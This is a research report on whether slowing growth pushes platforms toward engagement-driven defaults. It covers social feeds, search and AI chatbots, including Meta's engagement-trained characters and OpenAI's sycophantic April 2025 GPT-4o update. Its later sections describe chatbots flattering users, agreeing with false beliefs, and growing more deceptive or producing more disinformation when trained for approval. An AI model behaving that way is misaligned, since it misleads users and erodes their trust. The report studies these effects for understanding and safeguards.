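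People also spent about 5% less time on Facebook that quarter, or 50 million fewer hours a day, roughly two minutes per daily user. MarTech's *Facebook’s Q4 ad revenue swells despite decreases in time spent* reported that Facebook had already begun showing fewer viral videos, and that its executives said both the lost time and the lost North American users were by design. The drop in time spent should therefore not be counted among the causes of the ranking change.

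The new ranking relied on a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes the scoring, based on internal notes that CNN obtained. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, with a multiplier of 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from a stranger therefore scored 9 points, nearly twice the unadjusted score for an emoji reaction.

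Facebook's staff adopted the goal in November 2017 and had about a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used past experiments to predict which kinds of feedback would lead people to post more.

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had done much of what the company wanted. It had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. The Journal reported that time spent on Facebook declined, but according to a 2019 internal note that CNN saw, people spent more time looking at their feeds.

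But the formula gave no weight to whether a comment was friendly. Facebook researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. When a Facebook team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but according to an April 2020 memo by the team's leader, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

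Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. It also told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already considered likes, comments and shares, and that the launch followed research and three separate tests.

The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, which makes well-being a business concern. Facebook's actions when the motives diverged are more informative. In 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Zuckerberg had justified the original change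 by saying that passively watching such material was harmful, so well-being can't explain why Facebook brought it back.

Facebook's ranking change is good evidence that falling engagement can change a default, but poor evidence for the slowdown hypothesis as this report defines it, because revenue was still growing by nearly half each year. Facebook's finance chief had warned investors in late 2016 that advertising growth would slow as the feed ran out of room for more ads, but the documents that the Journal and CNN describe link the ranking change to interaction, not revenue. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook had also introduced emoji reactions in response to an earlier fall in conversation.

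### Google, 2019

On 5 February 2019, two Google advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well below target. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later reported revenue growth of 17% for that quarter, down from 26% a year earlier.

*Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), an email chain that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, attributes the shortfall to three problems. People were making fewer searches than forecast, especially on desktop computers. Google launched changes to its ads slightly later than the year before. Some advertisers, including carmakers and financial companies, were spending less than expected. The exhibit doesn't include figures for how far searches had fallen behind. Darin Fisher, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, suspected that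 Microsoft's rival browser was a significant factor, so competition may have caused some of the slowdown.

Google says it keeps its search staff away from advertising revenue so that money doesn't influence the results. The code yellow email acknowledged this principle and asked its recipients not to spread the news. But the recipients included Ben Gomes, the head of search, and Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why searches had slowed.

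When the emergency ended after about seven weeks, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that the "core query softness" continued and that the year was heading for "a bad miss". The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report on the trial, quotes a reply to Raghavan that Gomes drafted but never sent. In it, Gomes pointed out that his team could easily increase searches by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction, since people who mistype would then have to search again. In another email he worried that search was "getting too close to the money".

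Gomes testified that these were things Google would never do. He and Raghavan also agreed to stop using the raw number of searches as a target and to measure groups of searches instead. If the new measure counted several searches for the same thing as one group, it would have reduced the incentive to make people search twice.

The pressure continued into May. Another exhibit, Google (2023), is an email in which Jerry Dischler, one of the executives behind the code yellow, asked colleagues whether to reconsider a "rollback". He also asked about quick changes that would increase searches, to be launched with a "holdback", a group of users who keep the old version so that the company can measure the effect. His suggestions included "ranking tweaks" and a more prominent search box on the new tab page. The email doesn't show that Google adopted any of these ideas.

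The technology writer Ed Zitron has argued that Google made search worse. He suspects that a March 2019 update restored spammy sites that Google had pushed down. *Requiem for Raghavan*, a later piece in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, presents this as a hypothesis. Google called it "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable and said that its advertising systems do not affect ordinary search results.

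Google's denial doesn't rule out that it made its search results worse to get more searches, since a company can do that without its advertising systems affecting the ranking. But Zitron's evidence is mainly timing and the complaints of people who run websites, some of whom lose traffic in any large update. A convincing test would have compared the quality of results before and after March 2019 on a fixed set of searches.

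The court record shows that a revenue shortfall brought the head of search into discussions about how to get people to search more, but it doesn't show that a default changed. Advertisers may have been harmed more than users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* on search advertising discussed the code yellow as part of a case that Google's price increases had harmed advertisers. About a year after the emergency, Gomes left his post and Raghavan took over search as well as advertising. Critics see this as the real change, and it could have affected many later decisions, but outsiders can't trace one person's influence on a ranking system.

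### Twitter, 2016

Twitter originally showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. On 10 February 2016 it introduced an option to put the posts a user was most likely to care about at the top. It made this the default in mid-March, according to *Twitter's Feed is No Longer Live* (Morris, 2016).

Twitter published its quarterly results in a letter to shareholders on the day it announced the option (Twitter, 2016). It had 320 million monthly users, the same as the quarter before. Excluding people who followed accounts only by text message, the number had fallen from 307 million to 305 million. This was the first quarter without growth since Twitter listed its shares in 2013, according to Reuters' *Twitter’s Stock Tumbles As User Growth Stalls* (2016).

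Twitter's revenue growth was also slowing. Revenue rose 111% in 2014 and 58% in 2015, and in the last quarter of 2015 it was 48% higher than a year earlier. So Twitter meets the hypothesis's first condition much more clearly than Facebook does.

Documents from a shareholder lawsuit show that Twitter's executives had known about weak engagement for at least a year. In November 2014, Twitter told analysts that 48% of monthly users in its 20 largest markets came on any given day, and that raising this figure to 51% could bring in another $500 million of revenue, more than a third of its 2014 total. By the time Twitter reported its results the following February, the figure had dropped to 44.4%, and a briefing binder given to executives included the lower number. The law firm Goodwin describes these documents in its summary of a 2020 ruling, in which the judge found that a jury could conclude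 that executives knew of the decline while making misleading statements about it. Twitter agreed to settle for $809.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *Plaintiffs Reach $809.5 Million Settlement to Resolve Twitter Securities Class Action* (2021).

The binders show when executives learned of the problem, and the analyst presentation shows what more frequent use was worth to them, but neither explains why Twitter reordered the timeline. Twitter said publicly that the feature would help people catch up on posts they had missed, and that those who tried it posted more. It was more candid in its shareholder letter, where it listed the timeline among improvements to the core service, alongside fixes for confusing features that "inhibit usage and drive people away".

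Fewer than 2% of users turned the feature off, which Twitter took as a sign that users liked it. VentureBeat pointed out that some users might not have noticed the change or known they could reverse it. Twitter's *Q117 Shareholder Letter* reports that growth in daily users rose from 3% to 14% over the next year, but a US presidential election and other product changes came in the same period.

Of these cases, Twitter best fits the slowdown hypothesis. Its revenue growth fell, it stopped gaining users, its executives knew, and it then changed a default in a way that increased use. But in the same week that Twitter made ranking the default, Instagram announced that it too would stop showing posts in chronological order. Instagram was growing quickly and had passed 400 million monthly users a few months before. It gave almost the same reason as Twitter, that people were missing most of the posts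 in their feeds. Twitter's slowdown may have affected when it made the change, but Instagram decided on the same change without a slowdown.

### A growth target during fast growth

YouTube shifted its defaults toward engagement while it was growing rapidly. In January 2012 people were watching 4 billion videos a day on the site, up 25% in eight months. That March, YouTube changed its recommendations to favor videos that people would watch for longer over those they were likely to click on. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by about 20%.

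Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. Goodrow explains in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) that counting clicks rewarded misleading titles, and that watch time seemed a better sign that people valued a video. YouTube reached the goal in October 2016.

The prospect of much greater growth, rather than a slowdown, explains this change. Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg in 2019 that YouTube executives had rejected staff proposals to curb conspiracy videos in these years for fear of losing engagement. Watch time was probably a better measure than clicks, as YouTube said, but the company could still raise it by keeping people on the site.

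In January 2019, by contrast, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site. YouTube said that by the end of that year, Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

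YouTube's advertising revenue grew 36% in 2019, so it could accept some loss of viewing. The company said it wanted to improve recommendations and had listened to users' complaints, but advertisers, politicians and journalists had also criticized it for two years. The announcement came 11 days before the code yellow at Google, which Alphabet also owns. During a weak quarter for Alphabet, Google tried to get more searches while YouTube chose to give up viewing time.

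### When banks and app stores push for tighter rules

Tumblr, a blogging site known for allowing erotic art and pornography, banned most adult content in December 2018. Tumblr's growth had disappointed its owners for years. Yahoo paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013 and wrote off about two-thirds of that by 2016, after Tumblr missed its revenue target. The telephone company Verizon acquired Tumblr along with Yahoo in 2017.

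The slowdown hypothesis would predict looser rules at such a company, or at least no ban on material that drew a large part of its audience. Visits fell by about 30% within two months of the ban, the web-analytics company SimilarWeb estimated. Tumblr's chief executive said the ban would create a more welcoming community. Apple had removed Tumblr from its app store in November over child sexual abuse material, which may have hastened the ban, but a former engineer told Vox that work on it had begun about six months earlier. The engineer said Tumblr banned the material because Verizon couldn't sell advertising next to pornography.

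If that is right, disappointing revenue did lead Tumblr to change its rules, but in the direction advertisers wanted. The revenue-model explanation needs amending, because advertisers pay for attention only where they are willing to show their ads.

OnlyFans, where people pay to subscribe to individual creators, announced in August 2021 that it would ban sexually explicit material from October. Such material was its main business, and the company's revenue more than doubled that year. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that the ban was a response to banks refusing to handle payments to creators. Six days after the announcement, OnlyFans dropped the plan, saying its banks had given it the assurances it needed.

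Growth cannot have prompted the planned ban, because a company that depends on payments needs its banks no matter how fast it is growing. The speed of the reversal suggests that management never wanted the ban for its own sake.

| Case | What had slowed | What changed | Evidence of motive | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Nothing | Engagement tilt: longer viewing | Goal of ten times more viewing | Clicks rewarded misleading titles |
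| Twitter, 2016 | Users flat; revenue growth down from 111% to 58% | Engagement tilt: ranked timeline | Executives knew daily use was falling | Helps people catch up |
| Facebook, 2018 | Comments and posts; revenue growth down from 54% to 47% | Engagement tilt: MSI ranking | Documents cite falling interaction | Users' well-being |
| Tumblr, 2018 | Revenue below target | Tightening: adult content ban | Former engineer cites ad sales | A more welcoming site |
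| YouTube, 2019 | Little; ad revenue up 36% | Tightening: fewer borderline recommendations | Outside criticism; no internal document | Better recommendations |
| Google, 2019 | Searches and revenue; Alphabet's growth down from 26% to 17% | No change established | Emails seek more searches | Ads do not affect results |
| OnlyFans, 2021 | Nothing | Tightening, announced and withdrawn | Chief executive cites banks | The same |

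Revenue growth slowed sharply at Twitter and Google and fell short at Tumblr. Of the three, only Twitter clearly changed its defaults to favor engagement, and YouTube made a similar change without any slowdown. The three companies in the table that made such changes all sold advertising. This suggests that the revenue model may explain the changes, but there are too few cases to be sure.

### Famous failures make a poor sample

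These cases are also unrepresentative. We know what executives at Facebook, Google and Twitter were thinking because a former employee leaked documents or a court made them public. People leak documents and sue when they think a company has done something wrong, so we are much less likely to have internal documents from a platform that kept its defaults unchanged when growth slowed.

Uneven reporting can make slow growth appear to worsen products even when it has no effect. Suppose 100 platforms slow down, another 100 keep growing quickly, and 20 in each group make their products worse, so a slowdown makes no difference. Journalists might investigate half of the cases at the slowing companies but only a tenth of those at the growing ones, where high profits and happy investors attract less suspicion. The published record would then contain ten cases after a slowdown and two without one, and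 a reader would conclude that slow growth makes the problem five times as common.

Hindsight also creates bias, because every successful platform eventually slows down, so any complaint made late in its life will follow a slowdown. Complaints are also nearly constant. Ryan Moulton, a search engineer, observed in comments collected by Search Engine Roundtable that people have been saying for 20 years that Google has got worse, and he thought this was mostly because their expectations keep rising. Anyone who starts with a decline and looks back for a bad quarter will usually find one. Popular accounts of platform decay have this weakness because they tend to begin with products that people already resent.

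A better study would choose platforms by the date their growth slowed, before anyone looked at what they did next, and compare them with platforms that were still growing at the time. It would include companies that responded in more ordinary ways, such as Netflix, which lost about 1.2 million subscribers in the first half of 2022, then introduced a cheaper plan with ads and began charging people who shared accounts. Without internal emails, outsiders can't tell whether Netflix also adjusted its recommendations to keep people watching.

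### How a feed differs from a chatbot

A feed ranks posts that other people have made, and those people adapt to the ranking. Much of the harm at Facebook came from publishers and political parties that learned which posts the new formula promoted. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a similar formula would change the model's manner more than what outsiders produce. An engagement target that made posts on Facebook angrier would not necessarily make a chatbot angry. Users mostly talk to a chatbot alone, and flattery may hold their attention better than a quarrel.

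The costs also differ. Another minute in a feed costs the company almost nothing and lets it show another ad, while another chatbot reply uses expensive computing power and brings in no extra money if the user pays a fixed monthly fee. A subscription company wants people to come back often enough to renew, but it has less reason than Facebook did to prolong each visit. Advertising would change these incentives, and they may already be different for companion apps such as Replika, which sell an ongoing relationship.

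Feeds are also easier to adjust precisely than chatbots. Facebook's documents show that it lowered the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in 2020, to zero. Developers cannot control a chatbot's tone this directly through training. If they try to make it a little warmer, it may also agree more with false claims, and a researcher may find no single number whose change shows what the developers intended.

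Search is a closer parallel to a chatbot than a social feed is, since people usually use a search engine to find something out or get something done. Gomes disliked using the number of searches as a metric because a better search engine can answer a question in fewer searches. A company that judges its chatbot by the number of messages people send has the same problem, since a conversation can end early either because the first answer was clear or because the user gave up.

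## How does a growth target change what a model does by default?

A company that wants its chatbot to grow has to choose a metric to track, such as the share of users who return each day. That metric can then influence both the scores used in training and which version the company releases, so the model can become more engaging without anyone writing a rule that tells it to.

### How clicks become scores

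Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply, but users don't give scores. They press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two replies, or come back the next day. Developers usually convert choices between replies into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

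If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance. Developers train the reward model on pairs in which someone has already chosen a winner, adjusting the model to reduce the loss, −log P(winner beats loser). The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave the winner a 27% chance.

The formula doesn't include the reason people preferred a reply, so if they tend to prefer replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score. In the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

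Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees with it in 20% of its replies before training. If people choose the agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time, the agreeing reply scores 0.2 points higher. The effect of training then depends on β, which sets how strongly training favors higher scores. After training, the model agrees 23% of the time with β at 1, about 40% with β at 5, and 65% with β at 10, even though people's slight preference for agreement hasn't changed. The starting rate also matters a great deal, because a model that began by agreeing only 1% of the time would still be below 3% with β at 5. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, score gaps that favored agreement were common, and the gaps predicted which way the models' behavior moved.

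### Meta's characters

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of deliberately training a chatbot for engagement. The model powers the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with a public launch in July 2024. The team's stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which people used the product. Depth is the amount of use, such as messages sent, among those who used it at all.

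Developers can't train a model on these numbers directly because they can't calculate how a small change in the model would have altered a week of people's behavior. As a substitute, the team trained two preference models on pairs of replies that annotators had ranked by how engaging they were. One, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, scores each reply separately, and the other compares both replies and picks the better one.

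The team also trained one model to estimate the chance that a real user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another to estimate the chance of a thumbs-up. The team tried similar models for "love" reactions, thumbs-down and written feedback, but found them too unreliable to use.

Meta's team used these scores in training partly through *rejection sampling*. A model writes several replies to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, writes four replies, and replies that agree always score higher. Then 59% of the winning replies will agree with the user. After training the model on such examples, the team used reinforcement learning to raise the preference model's scores further.

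Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Nie and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 versions deployed after the launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The detailed results are somewhat weaker, with only four of the eight clearly raising both measures. The first version had slightly lower breadth than the one it replaced, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

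Some of the gains came from images. Letting users ask for them increased breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, which could also send them without being asked, added another 2.1%. The model's manner also changed. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth, and needless refusals on an internal test fell from 19.6% in the first version to 14.6% in the last. Some of this was deliberate, since annotators had instructions to flag needless refusals.

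Other changes happened without anyone rewarding them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model so using them couldn't earn points. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The researchers think the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

On safety, the paper describes automatic classifiers at several stages, human review of doubtful characters, and adversarial testing that a model must pass before release. It gives much less evidence about the results of these measures. Its table of evaluations for all 15 versions doesn't include the rate of safety violations or any measure of whether users became lonelier or more dependent.

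The paper discusses *overfitting* in more detail. This happens when a model learns to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing people. On real users' messages, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. But in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the reward model's rate below 65%, although version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, reached 68.1%. The limit is meant to protect the engagement target. A model that kept people chatting by flattering them would do well on both the reward model and the A/B test, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem.

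Meta's team found that thumbs-up data favored flattery. People often press the button at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to give these pleasantries high scores. For this and other reasons, the team used predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, not in reinforcement learning.

Slower growth can't explain why Meta trained these characters for engagement, because the team began six months before the product had any public users. The case fits the revenue-model explanation better, since Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising.

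### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to begin closely tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

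OpenAI was also training its models on users' choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies and asked which was better, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers. Early versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models.

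Daily users also rose, by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Staff could track GPT-4o's contribution to daily use on internal dashboards. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those choices in later updates.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

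HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks also had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In both accounts, managers chose to follow a favorable A/B test over the unfavorable judgment of their own experts.

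OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company published no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to undo the update late that Sunday.

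OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy. These changes involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory and fresher data. The Times reports a simpler internal finding, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The withdrawal didn't completely remove the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

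The April 2025 date counts against the slowdown hypothesis, because ChatGPT was still growing quickly then and its usage didn't flatten until months later. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices since before it became the default model in May 2024. So while OpenAI was still growing fast, it already had everything in place for a metric to change the default model's behavior, and had already put the metric ahead of its own experts' judgment.

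A slowdown could still increase the pressure, because managers who are missing a target may accept a larger risk for the same gain in users. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. But attributing later changes to slower growth would require evidence that OpenAI gave the metric more weight than it had in April, when it was already enough to decide a launch.

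### Does users' feedback really cause the flattery?

Both accounts of the April update attribute its sycophancy to users' feedback, and researchers commonly attribute sycophancy in general to training on human preferences. Two recent studies of open models complicate this explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Its three tests measured whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or validated users too readily in personal dilemmas.

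Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good replies, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. At that point, the three models echoed the user 80 to 92% of the time on the opinion test. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

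In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 open models dropped a correct answer when the user objected. This behavior was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every model after it. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models that had not been fine-tuned gave up correct answers 59 to 78% of the time. Such models are poor at holding a conversation, so the results may depend on how each team scored muddled replies. Neither study supports the idea that preference training alone creates sycophancy.

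These findings don't rule out an effect of growth metrics, because the developers of the open models didn't train on reactions from hundreds of millions of users or choose versions by how many people came back. At Meta, predicted user reactions also helped select the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that Yang and colleagues blame most. A company can therefore train a model to be engaging without any preference training, by selecting examples that kept earlier users talking. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' preferences.

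### Models trained to win an audience

Companies rarely publish how their A/B tests affect honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this in a simulation with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people read two competing messages, explained their thoughts and chose one of the messages. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people, each with a different biography.

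El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests against the original.

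| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
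| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts, and both increased in both models. In their summary, they report a 7.5% gain in social media engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. These figures are for Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. They also report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14% more deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different training methods. The increase in deceptive marketing is small in absolute terms, since Llama misrepresented about 23 of 1,024 products before text feedback and 27 after it.

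Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the figure for the simulated audience. This check covered only sales and compared how persuasive the descriptions were. It did not test whether people would notice or punish a false claim.

The harmful effects varied with how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

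The experiments show that selecting for approval can make a model less honest even when it is told to be honest. This didn't happen in every case, since Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about a chatbot's defaults, because the models wrote single messages to strangers and never had a conversation. The simulation doesn't represent a company's growth rate, so the results support the competition explanation as much as the slowdown hypothesis.

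### What can stop it

The most direct safeguard is a test that can block a launch. After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as reasons not to release a model, even if its A/B test looked good. Under that rule, HH's success with users would not have been enough to justify releasing it. But Model Behavior had also complained that HH was too eager to keep people talking, and a test for excessive agreement wouldn't necessarily catch that.

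OpenAI also promised to give more weight to its expert testers. This helps with problems that nobody has a test for yet, but only if managers accept the testers' judgment when it conflicts with the metrics, which they didn't do in April.

Developers can also intervene earlier, during training. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep users' feedback from having too much influence on later models. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. Developers would need a reliable way to recognize these replies. The penalty also wouldn't remove any sycophancy the model had before preference training, which accounted for nearly all the sycophancy in the three models Yang and colleagues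 studied. They recommend choosing better training data from the start.

User reactions now affect which model answers a message as well as how the reply is worded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses the model for each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which replies people prefer and when they switch models. If people prefer a quick, agreeable answer to a slower, more accurate one, the router could learn to choose the model that gives the quick answer. OpenAI also trains the router on measured correctness, which should limit this effect.

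A company could also change the metric. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that measures success by how many users return would count these people as successes. To correct this, it would also have to measure how users are doing, and be willing to release a version that they return to less often.

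Outsiders may be able to check whether a growth target changes what a model does by default. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Such records could show how often OpenAI has rejected a version of ChatGPT that won its A/B test.

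## What did OpenAI do when ChatGPT's growth slowed?

OpenAI's case is the most direct test so far of whether slowing revenue growth predicts changes in how a company's models behave by default. ChatGPT's growth has weakened more than once, and employees and investors have told journalists what executives said about it at the time.

### What slowed, and when

OpenAI publishes figures only occasionally, usually when they are good. Most other figures come from people who attended investor meetings or saw internal documents. The most detailed figures on time spent come from Apptopia, a company that tracks app use among a panel of more than 15 million people and sells its findings to investors. In the table, "official" means that OpenAI or its executives published the figure, "leaked" means that journalists got it from unnamed people or internal documents, and "press" means that it appeared in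 an article that didn't give its origin.

| Period | Revenue | Use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion annualised (official) | – |
| 2024 | $6 billion annualised (official) | 250 million weekly users in September (press) |
| February 2025 | – | 400 million weekly users (press) |
| July and August 2025 | $13 billion annualised (Epoch AI) | 28 minutes a day in the US (Apptopia) |
| October 2025 | – | 800 million weekly users (official); 20.5 minutes a day in the US (Apptopia) |
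| December 2025 | Over $20 billion annualised (official) | – |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion in the quarter (leaked) | 900 million weekly users (official) |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion in the quarter (leaked) | 1 billion monthly users (press) |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion in the quarter (leaked) | Nearly 1 billion weekly users (leaked) |
| October and November 2026 | About $50 billion annualised (leaked) | – |

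User growth slowed first. Weekly users doubled between February and October 2025, growing about 9% a month, based on figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Growth then fell to about 3% a month until February 2026, and to about 2% a month from then until July. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that weekly and daily user numbers "continue to produce all-time highs", which can be true even when growth is very slow.

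Time spent on ChatGPT seems to have fallen. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* puts the American average at 28 minutes a day on 30 July 2025 and 20.5 minutes by late October. Among Gen Z users, it fell from 31 minutes to 18. These comparisons start from the day of highest use, so they exaggerate the decline. But Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, which also uses Apptopia's data, found that the number of daily users had stopped growing by 10 September and that people were opening the app less often.

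Revenue kept growing quickly for longer. By Friar's figures, it tripled in 2024 and more than tripled in 2025. Tripling in a year takes average growth of about 32% a quarter. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). So its revenue growth had already slowed once before the plateau of late 2026.

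Executives knew sales were weak in early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year as Anthropic won business customers, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). Ynetnews' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO* reports that Friar had also warned colleagues that OpenAI might struggle to pay for future computing unless revenue growth picked up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) quotes her saying publicly that the company was "beating our plan at the highest level", though she declined to say that it had met every target.

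Growth then jumped to nearly 50% in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and for business products.

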